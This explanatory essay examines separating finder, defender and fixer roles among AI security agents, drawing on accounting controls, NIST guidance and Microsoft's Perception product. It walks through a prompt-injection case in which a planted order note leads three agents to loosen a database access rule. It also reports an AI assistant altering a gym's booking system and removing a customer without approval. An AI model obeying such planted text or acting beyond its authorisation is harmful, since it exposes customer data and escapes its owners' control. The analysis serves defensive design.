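# Separating the roles of finding, defending and fixing in teams of AI agents

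## The three roles and the claim made for separating them

In 2026, some organisations use teams of AI agents to secure their software, and some of those teams have separate agents for finding, defending and fixing. The finder looks for weaknesses, often by simulating an attack. The defender investigates alerts and findings and decides which are real threats. The fixer proposes or makes changes that remove a weakness. The finder is also called the red agent, the defender the blue agent and the fixer the green agent. Microsoft's *Rethinking security for the age of AI* uses these colours for the agents in Perception, a product that left preview in November 2026 (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview*). The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) notes that the colour scheme comes from common security terminology and predates the product.

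One reason to divide the work is that specialised agents may do it better. A more ambitious reason is that dividing authority limits the damage one agent can do if it is faulty (it makes a mistake, or pursues its goal in a way nobody wanted) or compromised (an attacker controls it). That claim rests on several assumptions that are easy to confuse, and telling them apart requires knowing how an agent acts.

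### What an agent is and how it acts

An AI agent is a program built around an AI model, usually a large language model, that takes actions as well as producing text. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by cyber security agencies from five countries, lists the usual parts as the model, external tools and data sources, a memory, and some procedure for planning. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) stress independence in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They define an agent as making decisions and acting with limited human supervision to reach complex goals.

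A language model only turns text into more text, so ordinary software called the harness connects it to everything else. The harness sends the model its instructions, the goal and a list of tools with their descriptions. The model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as running a database query. The harness runs the query, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message that the task is finished. All the information the agent receives during the task arrives as text in this loop, and strangers may have written some of it.

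Because AI agents use real tools, their mistakes can have real effects. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, which its user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not undo.

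An agent needs a credential, such as a password, key or token, to use a tool on a protected system. The system uses the credential to check who is calling, which is authentication, and then decides what that caller may do, which is authorization. A principal is any person or agent that holds permissions and to whom the system can attribute actions. The Australian Signals Directorate advises developers to make every agent a distinct principal with its own keys, and warns that attackers can steal keys that organisations share across several agents.

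Even a well-chosen credential may permit more than its owner meant to allow. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that notices the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it to keep invoices from being held up. The payment system may well permit both the supplier and the amount, yet nobody asked the agent to enter into a contract. An employee would recognise a new commitment and ask first, while conventional software would stop because renewals fall outside its rules. The agent can improvise like an employee and act at the speed of software, which makes it useful but also makes its permissions matter so much.

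When several agents work together, an orchestrator, which can be a program or an agent, assigns tasks to the others and passes results between them. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends that most uses start with a pattern in which a lead agent plans the job, delegates parts of it to subagents and combines what they return. Each subagent works with its own separate text, and anything it discovers must pass through the orchestrator to reach another subagent. Anthropic warns that critical details often disappear after several such handoffs. A simpler component can also connect the agents. In a security operation that Anthropic describes, a triage agent classifies incoming alerts, and a router sends each one to the agent that investigates alerts of that type.

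### An online shop with an open database

Suppose an online shop keeps its customers' names, addresses and orders in a hosted database, with one row per order. The shop's pages query the database directly from the visitor's browser, so the database needs an access rule to determine which rows each visitor may see. The rule should return a row only to the logged-in customer it belongs to, but by mistake it returns any row to anyone. The shop looks normal because its own pages request only the right rows. But a stranger who writes a request by hand can download the entire table.

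Many real databases have this problem. Loupia (2026), in *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles*, reports that researchers at the security company UpGuard could read 16,326 databases hosted by Supabase without credentials, and that more than half contained personal data. The researchers blame applications built by AI coding agents. Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of known vulnerabilities, describes weak row-level rules in sites generated with the Lovable platform that let anyone on the internet alter arbitrary tables as well as read them. The supplier disputes the entry, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in their own application.

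In the shop, the finder sends the database a request without logging in and gets a stranger's home address back. It reports the rule, the request it sent and the reply.

The defender compares this report with the database's access log. A visitor who fetches two or three rows is probably a customer looking at an order, but one who fetched forty thousand rows on Sunday night is not. The defender uses this evidence to judge whether the weakness is real, whether anyone is already exploiting it, and how urgent the repair is.

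The fixer then rewrites the rule so that it returns each row only to the customer it belongs to, and checks that customers can still see their own orders. The orchestrator passes the report from the finder to the defender and the confirmed finding from the defender to the fixer.

These jobs require different permissions. The finder needs to send requests that any outsider could send, the defender needs to read logs, and only the fixer needs to change the rule. Under the principle of least privilege, the owner would grant each agent only the permissions its task requires.

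### Division of labour and separation of duties

To save time, the owner might create one administrator credential and give it to all three agents, with instructions assigning each one a job. The shop would then have division of labour, meaning that different agents have different tasks, whatever each is permitted to do. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) observes that designers often give agents distinct roles, such as planner, executor and reviewer, and that doing so can improve efficiency and performance. The shop could have both the distinct roles and these benefits with a shared credential.

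The shop would lack separation of duties, a rule that no single party can complete a sensitive operation alone. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, frames the rule in terms of approval, saying that no one party should both propose and approve a sensitive operation. With the shared credential, any of the three agents can rewrite the rule, delete the table or give itself a new account, so an attacker who takes over the finder gains control of the shop. The owner may even be worse off than with a single agent, because an attacker can steal the same credential from any of the three.

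Giving each agent its own limited credential is a big improvement, but it does not by itself separate duties. The fixer can still make any change to the access rule at any time. Separation for this operation begins when the database applies the fixer's change only after the defender has approved it.

| Arrangement in the shop | Who can change the access rule | Division of labour | Separation of duties for rule changes |
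|---|---|---|---|
| All three agents share one administrator credential | Any one of them | Yes | No |
| Each agent has its own credential, limited to its task | The fixer alone | Yes | No |
| As above, and each change needs the defender's approval | The fixer and the defender together | Yes | Yes |

In the last arrangement, the fixer and the defender are a minimal sufficient coalition, a group that can bring about the outcome but needs every member to do so. Adding agents does not always create such a coalition. *AuthorityLens* (2026) distinguishes authority separation from authority replication, in which the extra agent is just another independent holder of existing authority.

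*L3M* (2026), which describes a software environment for running agents, gives an example of a genuine split between roles. One agent builds a program and another runs it. The builder cannot run the program and the runner cannot alter it, so neither agent alone can write a harmful program and run it.

Separation of duties applies to particular operations, so a team may separate one and leave another under one agent's control. The shop's owner could require two agents for every rule change but forget that the fixer's credential also lets it delete backups.

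### The argument in four premises

The claim about damage compares two shops. In one, a single agent holds every permission that finding, defending and fixing require. In the other, three agents hold them separately. The claim is that when one agent goes wrong, the worst outcome is milder in the shop with three. Spelled out, the argument for it has four premises:

1. Serious harm requires more than one role.
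2. The system enforces the division between roles.
3. The agents do not fail together.
4. No agent can steer another into misusing its authority.

If all four conditions hold, an agent that goes wrong can use only its own permissions, which are not enough to cause serious harm, and the other agents neither make the same mistake nor use their own permissions on its behalf.

*Serious harm requires more than one role.* For the shop, serious harm would include strangers obtaining the customer table, the table being lost or corrupted, and a weakness staying open while the owner believes it has been closed. The premise is that no single agent can cause any of these. If the fixer writes a dangerous rule, the rule must not take effect without the defender's approval. If the defender wrongly dismisses a genuine finding, it must not be able to hide that finding, which might mean that the finder's reports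 also go to the owner. If the finder discovers how to read the whole table, it must not be able to copy the table elsewhere. OpenAI's "maximum completed effect" is a useful measure here. It is the most consequential thing an agent can bring about before somebody else has to make an independent decision. The premise holds in the shop if the maximum completed effect of each of the three agents is tolerable.

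*The system enforces the division between roles.* The owner could write in the fixer's instructions that it must wait for the defender's approval, or could set up the database so that an unapproved change has no effect, whatever the fixer attempts. The premise refers to the second arrangement. As Jing puts it, "a prompt is a request, not an enforcement mechanism". Enforcement has to come from outside the model, such as from a policy gate (ordinary software that allows or refuses each proposed action by fixed rules) or a sandbox (a boundary set by the operating system on what a running program can reach). It also has to cover the credentials. If the three agents run on one machine and the finder can open the file containing the fixer's key, the two in effect share a credential.

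*The agents do not fail together.* Suppose the fixer replaces the faulty rule with one that returns any row to anyone who has logged in. People without an account now get nothing, but every customer can read every other customer's address. The defender is supposed to notice this before approving the change. But if both agents run on the same model, the defender may make the same mistake as the fixer and count data as exposed only when people who have not logged in can read it. The finder may then repeat its original request, get nothing back and report the weakness closed.

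Suppose the fixer writes a bad rule in one repair out of twenty, and the defender overlooks one bad rule in ten. If the defender's oversights are unrelated to the kind of mistake the fixer makes, a bad rule gets through in one repair out of two hundred. If the defender overlooks exactly the mistakes the fixer makes, the rate stays at one in twenty and the defender's approval achieves nothing. Correlated failure is the tendency of two agents to fail on the same cases more often than chance predicts, and the claim for separating the roles assumes that the shop's agents have little of it.

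*No agent can steer another into misusing its authority.* The shop stores customers' notes to the courier in the database with their orders. An attacker places an order with a note saying that the shop's delivery partner has lost access and that the access rule must allow the partner's account to read all rows. The finder reads this row during a test and repeats the note in its report as a second fault. The defender trusts the report and approves the repair, and the fixer carries it out, although neither the attacker nor the finder had permission to change the rule. Planting instructions in material that an agent will read is called prompt injection.

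Security engineers call an agent in the fixer's position a confused deputy, meaning a party with authority that is led to use it for someone who lacks it. The Australian Signals Directorate describes the same pattern in a procurement agent, whose broad access to financial systems lets an attacker approve payments through carefully worded requests. According to an industry analysis quoted by Jing, separation of duties works among people because nobody can approve their own request, but agents can do so by routing requests through each other. The confused deputy problem differs from failing together, where two agents get the same case wrong without either causing the other's mistake. Here the finder's report misleads the defender and the fixer. Every permission check in the shop still passes, because the defender did approve the change and the fixer was entitled to make it.

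## Separation of duties in accounting, security and computer operations

Computer security borrowed separation of duties from businesses, which used it to prevent theft long before software existed. Accountants assign three jobs to different people: holding an asset (custody), keeping its records, and approving transactions that involve it.

Suppose a cashier looks after a shop's money and a bookkeeper records the sales. If the cashier pockets $500, the till will be $500 short of the recorded sales. Someone who did both jobs could take the money and delete $500 of sales from the records, so that the till and the records still matched.

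Requiring a second person's approval protects payments in a similar way. *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997) describes an employee who can both create and approve purchase orders, and so can easily approve a phony order and keep the money. If different people must do the two steps, the fraud requires a conspiracy, which is still possible but more likely to be discovered.

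### The theft in Dixon, Illinois

Rita Crundwell was comptroller and treasurer of Dixon, a city of about 16,000 people, and could handle a payment from start to finish. She stole $53.7 million over two decades, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Illinois, in *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Sentenced To Nearly 20 Years*.

In December 1990 she opened a bank account in the city's name that she alone controlled. She moved city money into it through a genuine city fund and forged invoices to explain the payments. In September 2009 she moved $350,000 into the secret account with a cheque payable to "Treasurer" and justified it with a fake state invoice for a sewer project. She spent $225,000 of the money on a horse named Pizzazzy Lady.

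Dixon had outside auditors, but their annual audits found nothing out of the ordinary, according to WGBH's *Alleged $30M Theft By Comptroller Stuns Ill. City* (2012). Crundwell had forged 159 invoices to show them, and she collected the city's mail so that nobody else would see the secret account's statements. Sauk Valley Media (2012) found that in the last three audits, the auditor made clear in his report on internal controls that he was not commenting on the controls' quality.

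More sceptical checkers might have caught Crundwell anyway. Sawayda (2015) notes in *Fraud in Dixon Illinois* that one forged invoice was dated November 31, and that the accounting firm Clifton Gunderson worked for her personally as well as for the city. The bank let her open the account alone, although it normally required other people to take part. The city eventually recovered about $40 million from the bank and two accounting firms.

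The theft came to light in October 2011, when Crundwell was away on a long unpaid holiday. The employee covering for her asked the bank for all of the city's statements, according to the criminal complaint from the U.S. Department of Justice. Until then, according to Sawayda, Crundwell had told this employee which accounts to request. Because the new request went straight to the bank instead of through Crundwell, it exposed a theft that years of audits had missed.

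Dixon nominally had independent checks, but the checkers relied on documents that Crundwell had selected or forged. A team of agents could repeat this mistake. If the online shop's defender approves a repair after reading only the fixer's description of it, a faulty fixer can get a dangerous rule approved by describing it wrongly. The defender needs to read the actual rule in the database.

The case shows how much one person can take when duties are not separated, though a single case cannot show how much fraud separation prevents on average, because towns where it works don't make the news. The city changed its procedures in response. A new finance director arranged the work so that nobody, including her, could complete a whole process alone, and the mail now goes straight to City Hall. Security Magazine reports that the director of a state association of finance officers also recommended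 requiring two signatures on cheques. A second signature might not have stopped the fraud, because the paperwork for the sewer payment was in order and the signer would have had to check that the sewer existed.

### How the rule entered computer security

In 1973 the computer scientist Roger Needham observed that a lock requiring two keys is more robust than one requiring a single key. Simon and Zurko trace the principle in computing to Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, who credited Needham and in 1975 listed "separation of privilege" among eight principles for protecting information in computers. If different people or programs hold the keys, then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to expose the information. Because the principle covers accidents, it is relevant to an agent that makes a mistake without meaning harm.

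In 1987, David Clark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney brought the accountants' version of separation of duties into computer security. Their paper compared military and commercial security, and prompted a workshop that October, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records. Clark and Wilson proposed two main defences against fraud and error, which were letting users change data only through procedures that keep the records consistent with each other, and separating duties.

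They needed both because a computer can check that its records agree with each other but usually cannot check that they agree with the world, for example that the goods listed are actually in the warehouse. Crundwell's sewer payment had a matching cheque and invoice, so a program comparing the two would have passed it. Clark and Wilson proposed dividing an operation into parts and having a different person carry out each one, so that several people would have to vouch for a false record.

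Their standard example was a purchase, which Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, break into four steps:

1. Order the goods.
2. Check the invoice against the order.
3. Confirm that the right goods have arrived.
4. Authorise the payment.

A company could give these tasks to four different people, but it may not want to separate them fully. It might let the person who placed the order also check the invoice, as long as somebody else authorises the payment.

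### Static and dynamic separation

A company can enforce such a rule in two main ways. Under static separation, it assigns permissions so that no one person ever has enough to complete the task. Under dynamic separation, a person may hold all the permissions, but the system limits how they can use them, often by recording who did what to each order.

Simon and Zurko consider static separation too rigid for most organisations, because people often have legitimate reasons to act in both roles. They distinguish several dynamic versions, and the table shows what each would mean for Bob, who works at a company where every purchase must be created, approved and paid for.

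| Version | What the rule forbids | What Bob can do |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Holding two conflicting roles | Create orders or approve them, but never both |
| Simple dynamic | Using two conflicting roles at the same time | Create an order, then switch roles and approve it |
| Object-based | Acting twice on the same item | Approve other people's orders but not his own |
| Operational | Holding roles that together cover the whole task | Create and approve the same order, if he cannot also pay for it |
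| History-based | Doing every step of the task for the same item | Hold all three permissions, if somebody else does at least one step of each order |

The simple dynamic version does little to separate duties. Li and colleagues point out that a user can finish one session, start another in the second role and complete the task alone. They see its real purpose as least privilege, since it limits what a person can do at any one moment.

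Commercial practice was often more elaborate than the early theory. Nash and Poland studied a widely used product for protecting financial transactions that met neither the US military's security criteria nor Clark and Wilson's rules, yet enforced a sensible policy. The company using it had two groups of authorising officers. Each day a manager chose one or two people from each group, and every transaction needed an officer from both. However, Simon and Zurko note that the product's documentation suggested small companies could let the manager and the officers share roles.

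### Requiring at least k people

Li and colleagues give separation of duties an exact definition. Suppose a sensitive task requires the permissions p₁, …, pₙ, and the company wants it to take at least k people, where k is more than 1 and no more than n. They write this policy as

ssod⟨{p₁, …, pₙ}, k⟩

Let P(u) be the set of permissions that user u holds. The company satisfies the policy if, for every choice of k − 1 users,

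P(u₁) ∪ … ∪ P(uₖ₋₁) does not contain all of p₁, …, pₙ.

In words, no group of k − 1 people has everything the task needs. When k is 2, this is the ordinary rule that nobody can complete the task alone.

Li and colleagues apply the definition to the purchase, with three employees who hold these roles:

| Employee | Roles | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Warehouse, Finance | Confirm goods, authorise payment |
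| Bob | Accounting, Quality | Check invoice, order |
| Carl | Engineering | Order |

The company wants ordering and paying to involve at least two people, and the whole purchase to involve at least three. It meets the first requirement, because Alice can pay but not order, while Bob and Carl can order but not pay. It fails the second, because Alice and Bob together have all four permissions. They form a minimal sufficient coalition, and the policy requires every such coalition to have at least three members.

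Carl does not help, because Bob can already do everything Carl can, a situation called authority replication. But if the company takes Bob out of the Quality role, Carl becomes the only person who can order, and a purchase requires all three employees. The company can therefore achieve separation by removing a permission, without hiring anybody.

### Why mutually exclusive roles may not be enough

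In most access control software, an administrator declares certain pairs of roles mutually exclusive, so that nobody can hold both. This is easy to enforce because the software only has to check each person's roles, not those of a group. But the rule may not achieve what the company wants.

Suppose the administrator makes Engineering and Finance mutually exclusive to stop anyone from both ordering and paying. In the example, the Quality role can also place orders, so an employee in Quality and Finance could order goods and pay for them without breaking the rule. The administrator must exclude that pair too, and check again whenever a role gains a permission. Exclusions between roles don't help if one role includes every permission the task needs.

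Job changes can also undermine separation of duties. Bob might place an order, lose permission to order when he changes jobs, and then receive permission to authorise payments. He could now authorise payment for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once. Li and colleagues suggest cancelling unfinished orders when someone loses a permission, or keeping a history of who worked on them.

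Exclusions can also be stricter than necessary. To guarantee three people per purchase, Li and colleagues' example bars anyone from holding more than one of the Warehouse, Accounting and Finance roles. This would force Alice to give up a role even though the company would already satisfy both policies once Bob left Quality.

A company could avoid these problems by checking the policy directly. For k = 2 this is easy, because the company only has to look at each person's permissions. For k = 3 it has to look at pairs, and 100 employees make 4,950 pairs. The work grows quickly with k, and Li and colleagues prove that the general problem is coNP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Checking whether a set of exclusions guarantees a policy is just as hard, even when the policy only forbids acting alone.

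With three agents, the owner of the online shop could do the check by hand. The hard part would be listing the permissions. Li and colleagues assume that having one permission never implies having another, but because the fixer can rewrite the access rule, it can also give itself permission to read every customer's order.

### Rules for running computer systems

Government standards routinely require separation of duties. Control AC-5 of NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* requires an organisation to identify and document which duties need separation, and to set people's access to match. In one of NIST's examples, the staff who administer access controls do not also administer audits. Someone who did both could grant a suspicious permission and then remove the evidence. NIST also advises organisations to look across all their systems, because one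 person's duties in two different systems may be dangerous in combination.

AC-5 lets each organisation decide which duties to separate, so two organisations can both comply and have very different protection. Another control, dual authorisation, is more specific and requires two authorised people to approve a chosen command before it runs. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. It also tells organisations to consider the risk of requiring two people when safety depends on an immediate response.

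Software teams often apply the principle by separating development, where programmers write and test code, from production, the live system that customers use. P-SSCRM's *Separation of duties*, part of a framework for managing risks in software supply chains, gives the example of barring contracted developers from moving their own code into production. Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties* divides the work further, listing development, testing, administration and security as jobs for different people.

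In some organisations, a change approval board must also approve changes to live systems before they go ahead. Its members usually come from outside the team that wrote the change.

### Whether outside approval reduces failures

DORA, a long-running research programme on software delivery, has surveyed people who work on software. In 2019 and later, it found that organisations requiring approval from outside the team, such as from a board, delivered changes more slowly and had no fewer failures.

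That is a problem for the usual defence of these boards. If they prevented a large share of failures in otherwise similar organisations, the effect should have appeared in the surveys. But the organisations chose their own procedures, possibly because of past failures. Suppose 20% of a company's changes fail, and it sets up a board that cuts the figure to 15%. If companies that never needed a board also have a 15% failure rate, a survey will show no difference, even though the board worked. Similarly, banks may have both boards and slow releases because regulators watch them closely. Respondents also report their own results, and may disagree about what counts as a failure.

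The surveys provide even less evidence about sabotage and fraud. They count changes that cause trouble in production, such as an outage that the team has to repair. A backdoor that works as its author intended would not count as a failed change. Separation of duties is also meant to prevent deliberate harm of this kind, which is too rare for a survey of ordinary releases to measure.

The results also aren't evidence against involving a second person. In peer review, another developer, usually on the same team, reads the code and approves it before release. If the system blocks unapproved code, this is separation of duties with k = 2, as it is with a board. But a colleague knows the program and can read a small change line by line soon after the author writes it. A board often meets on a schedule and works from summaries of many changes, so its members may have little chance of spotting a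 mistake in the code.

On the other hand, a colleague may be less independent. Two developers who work together can share blind spots or be reluctant to challenge each other. Crundwell had friends at Clifton Gunderson and played on its softball team in the 1980s. A good reviewer needs to understand the work and be willing and able to see what its author missed, and it can be hard to find one person who meets both requirements. The same trade-off comes up when choosing a defender to check a fixer's work.

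### One group that changes the system

Emergencies call for a different arrangement. *Managing Incidents*, a chapter from Google's book on keeping large online services running, describes a hypothetical outage that spreads from one data centre to the next. Mary, the engineer on call, is trying to fix it. A colleague phones Malcolm for help, and he deploys a change without telling Mary. The servers restart with his change and then crash.

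Google calls this freelancing, and prevents it by dividing the work into four roles. The incident commander keeps track of the whole situation and assigns the jobs. Only the operations team may modify the system during the incident. One person keeps everyone informed, and another handles longer-term matters, such as recording how the system has changed so that staff can restore it later. According to Google's *Incident Management Guide*, people receive these roles because of what they know about the incident, regardless of their rank in the company.

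Like letting only the shop's fixer change the access rule, this prevents conflicting changes and makes it clear who is responsible for each one, but it does not separate duties. Google presents it as an advantage that people with clear roles "need not second-guess their colleagues", whereas dual authorisation relies on the approver doing so. An organisation may reasonably want the first arrangement during an outage, when delay is harmful, and dual authorisation for routine changes.

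### Red, blue and green teams

The names red team and blue team come from military exercises, in which red plays the enemy and blue defends. In computer security, a red team attacks its own organisation's systems with permission, and a blue team tries to detect and stop attacks. Separating the teams makes the test more realistic, since people who test their own defences are likely to try the attacks they have already prepared for.

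Neither the red team nor the blue team necessarily writes the software, so a third group often has to fix what they find. Wright (2017), in *Orange Is the New Purple*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, called this group the yellow team. Red teams were breakers, blue teams were guardians, and the developers on the yellow team were builders. Mixing red and blue made purple, which was already a name for attackers and defenders working together. Mixing red and yellow made orange, for attackers teaching developers to think about threats.

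The green team combined blue and yellow, with defenders and developers working together to make attacks easier to detect and investigate. They would improve the software's logs, close gaps in detection and keep a closer watch on code they knew to be insecure. In the shop, a green team might make the database record every request for customer data, so that the defender could see who had downloaded the table.

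The green agent in Microsoft's Perception fixes weaknesses, which would mostly be the yellow team's work in Wright's scheme. Wright used green for a form of collaboration, which she said did not need to be formal. She wanted separate teams to share what they knew. An organisation can do that and still separate duties, because a developer can learn from a defender without gaining the defender's permissions.

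## Red, blue and green agents in use in 2026

Microsoft announced Perception on 27 July 2026 under the name Project Perception. A public preview opened on 3 August, and the product became generally available on 17 November. Customers run it inside Microsoft Defender, the company's security platform, and pay by usage. Perception is a good test of the argument for dividing authority, because Microsoft promises both specialised roles and less time between finding a problem and fixing it, and these aims can conflict.

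### How Perception is built

Microsoft describes Perception as six layers. The table shows what each might do if the owner of the online shop installed it.

| Layer | What it does | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Signals and sensors | Record activity on devices, accounts, applications and clouds | The database logs a request for forty thousand rows |
| Context | Combines the records into a map of the organisation's systems and how they connect | The map links the database to the website and to the staff who administer it |
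| Models | Interpret the information | A model concludes that the visitor had not logged in |
| Harness | Assigns work to agents and chooses a model for each task | The harness gives the case to an agent that investigates attacks |
| Agents | Find, investigate and fix problems | The agent recommends blocking the visitor |
| Actuators | Carry out changes | The firewall blocks the visitor |

*Microsoft Perception è ora generalmente disponibile* (Spcnet.it, 2026) reports that Microsoft counts more than 165 trillion signals a day, from its own products and over 500 connectors to other companies' products. No model could read all of that, so the context layer condenses it first.

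The context and the actuators matter most for dividing authority. Agents of all three colours read the same context, so any mistake in it affects them all. The actuators isolate devices, revoke access and make other changes, so an agent without permission to use them can study the shop but not alter it.

The harness also contains its own agent. *Microsoft’s Project Perception Bets on Agents That Act, Not Just Alert* (Montenegro, 2026) describes an orchestrator agent that routes work and a message bus (a shared channel) that carries context between agents. Another Microsoft product, Agent 365, manages the agents' identities. To find out which agents can change what, a customer therefore has to check the orchestrator's permissions as well as those of the coloured agents.

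Work in Perception follows playbooks, which are plans for combining agents to reach a particular goal. In *What's new with Microsoft Perception at Ignite 2026*, Microsoft (2026) explains that staff can choose a playbook or describe what they need in a chat. The playbooks for triage and investigation can also start automatically, before an analyst opens the alert. Perception keeps a record of each piece of work, called a session, which includes the agents' activity, their recommendations and any human approvals, according to United Nations University's *Project Perception Is in Public Preview. Now Comes the Evidence Test* (2026).

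### The agents Microsoft released in November

Spcnet.it lists eight agents, of which six were generally available in November.

| Colour | Agent | Job | Status in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Recon | Maps the places where an attacker could get in | Generally available |
| Red | Web App Pen Test | Tests authorised web applications for weaknesses | Preview |
| Blue | Alert Triage | Decides which alerts are real threats | Generally available |
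| Blue | Attack Investigation | Reconstructs an attack and recommends a response | Generally available |
| Blue | Threat Intelligence | Turns outside reports about attackers into structured findings | Generally available |
| Blue | Detection Authoring | Writes rules for spotting attacks and tests them on the customer's past data | Generally available |
| Green | Posture Prioritization | Decides which weaknesses matter most | Generally available |
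| Green | Risk Reduction | Proposes changes and coordinates updates | Preview |

Kovacs lists only the four blue agents and the Recon Agent as generally available. The two accounts differ on the Posture Prioritization Agent. A course listing from the training provider Nanfor includes posture prioritization among six areas of work that Perception's agents cover, but it doesn't show whether the agent had left preview.

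On either account, Microsoft was still testing the Risk Reduction Agent when it took Perception out of preview, though customers could try it. This is the only agent on the list whose job is to change the customer's systems, so the finished agents were mostly defenders, plus one finder that maps weaknesses.

### From a finding to a fix

Suppose the shop runs on Microsoft's cloud behind Azure Front Door, a service that can block suspicious requests before they reach the shop. The owner authorises the Web App Pen Test Agent to test the site.

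The agent requests the details of an order without logging in, and the shop returns a stranger's address. After reading the site's replies, the agent decides that the weakness is exploitable. It then writes a report that identifies the affected part of the site, states how severe the problem is and includes a working demonstration of the attack. None of this requires permission to change the shop.

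The owner now needs to know whether a real attacker got there first. The Attack Investigation Agent can read activity on devices, accounts, email and cloud services, including activity that didn't trigger an alert. It then works out what the attacker reached. This agent can read far more than the finder can, but Microsoft describes its output as a recommendation, such as to isolate a device.

However, it investigates threats that triage has already confirmed. If nobody has attacked the shop yet, there may be no alert to triage, and some other agent has to judge whether the weakness is worth fixing. In July, Microsoft gave that job to the blue agents, which would "determine what represents meaningful risk". In November, Microsoft wrote that green agents "identify the exposures that matter most".

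The Posture Prioritization Agent is therefore a defender by function, although Microsoft colours it green. A red agent could pass a weakness to a green agent that judges it, and that agent could pass it to another green agent that proposes the repair, without a blue agent taking part. The owner could still give the two green agents different permissions, but would have to check each agent's permissions individually because they can't be inferred from its colour.

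The Risk Reduction Agent then proposes a change, such as new firewall rules for Azure Front Door, an example given by Spcnet.it. In the shop, the agent might propose refusing all requests for orders from visitors who haven't logged in. It can also coordinate updates through Intune, Microsoft's tool for managing an organisation's devices. The IT team keeps final control over deployment in both cases.

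A firewall rule would protect the shop quickly but leave the faulty access rule in the database. A permanent repair requires changing the shop's own code or settings. Forrester's *Microsoft’s Project Perception Announcement And How To Implement It Right* describes early demonstrations in which green agents wrote a fix and opened a pull request, a proposed code change that other people can review before accepting it. That safeguard is lost if the agent has permission to accept its own pull requests.

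Perception can require a person's approval before a high-impact change takes effect. According to United Nations University, the person can read the agent's reasoning and approve the action, reject it, suggest an alternative or stop the session. Trent (2026), in *THE PROMPT for Microsoft Security*, expects security staff to spend less time on routine investigation and more on judging agents' reasoning and deciding what agents may access or change.

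The agent's reasoning may be no more reliable than Crundwell's invoices, so the approver needs to read the firewall rule itself or, better, test it on a copy of the shop.

### Who carries out the fix

Microsoft's descriptions of the green agents differ on whether they make changes themselves.

| Source | Microsoft's wording | Who makes the change |
|---|---|---|
| July announcement | "take corrective actions" | The agent |
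| November announcement | "coordinate remediation" | Unclear |
| Product page, overview | "remediate and harden" | The agent |
| Product page, answers to common questions | "recommend actions" | Somebody else |

The difference determines how much an agent can do on its own. An agent that can only recommend firewall rules can at worst give bad advice, but one that can deploy them could lock every customer out of the shop with a single mistaken rule.

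An agent that "coordinates" updates through Intune might give the IT team a list of laptops to update, or it might schedule the installation on all of them.

The more cautious descriptions probably fit the product better, at least in 2026, and the bolder ones may describe what Microsoft wants it to become. Montenegro reports that Microsoft left autonomous remediation out of the preview. Microsoft planned to add reversible actions, such as isolating a machine, later in the year and to keep requiring human approval for riskier ones, such as patching a server. In November, Spcnet.it still described the IT team as controlling deployment.

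United Nations University describes the green agents as "proposing or executing" defensive actions. Which they do may vary by customer, since each organisation sets its own permissions. The shop's owner could check whether the agent's credential would let it deploy a rule without approval. If it would, only the software that makes the agent ask first prevents it from doing so.

### Wiz and other products

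Forrester notes that the security company Wiz released red, blue and green agents before Microsoft did, along with ways for users to coordinate them. In Forrester's view, Perception is new mainly because its own architecture coordinates the agents and connects finding, judging and fixing in one loop.

Users who coordinate the agents themselves can have a person review findings before a fix begins. For example, the shop's owner can read the red agent's reports and withhold any that look false from the green agent. If the owner instead sets up a rule that forwards every report, any check has to come later. In Perception, the harness passes on the work, and a person can refuse mainly when asked to approve a critical action.

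Other products only propose changes to the code. Google's CodeMender rewrites vulnerable code and tests the result, but Montenegro notes that it gives the patch to a developer before deployment. Microsoft's MDASH, a separate tool that scans source code, lets developers review its corrections on their own computers or receive them as automatic pull requests, according to Spcnet.it.

In the traditional process, an analyst who finds a weakness often files a ticket asking another team to deal with it. The developer who picks up the ticket has to understand the problem before writing a fix, and may discover that the analyst was wrong. A pull request already contains the fix, which saves a lot of time and lets the reviewer see exactly what will change. But approving a plausible fix is easier than working out independently what the fix should be, so a pull request may get a less thorough check than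 a ticket.

### The case for speed

Microsoft wants to shorten this process because, it argues, attackers have become much faster. A year before the November announcement, a campaign using a phishing kit called EvilTokens took about fourteen days. Microsoft later observed comparable activity that took 85 minutes, about 237 times faster, and grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000.

The two campaigns show that a serious attack can be over in less time than many companies take to answer a ticket. Two examples are too few to establish how much faster attacks have become on average, and Microsoft chose ones that help sell its product.

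Microsoft also argues that defenders have more to fix than people can handle. Spcnet.it relays these figures from the company:

- Researchers and companies published over 96,000 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with about 40,000 in 2024.
- Organisations fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities on a US government list of those known to be exploited in 2025.
- Nearly two weeks after the disclosure of a flaw in the programming language PHP, about 29 million PHP services were still exposed to the internet.

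Montenegro adds Microsoft's claim that one Perception workflow compresses roughly 146 hours of specialists' time.

These figures strongly support automating triage and investigation. Whether they also justify removing the human approval step depends on how long approval takes and what the person is approving.

Suppose an attack on the shop will take 85 minutes, and the agents need 15 minutes to confirm it and recommend isolating a server. If someone on call approves within 10 minutes, at least an hour of the attack can still be prevented. If the request arrives at 2 a.m. and nobody approves it until 8 a.m., the attack will have ended hours earlier. In a fourteen-day campaign, the same six-hour wait would take up less than 2% of the attack's duration.

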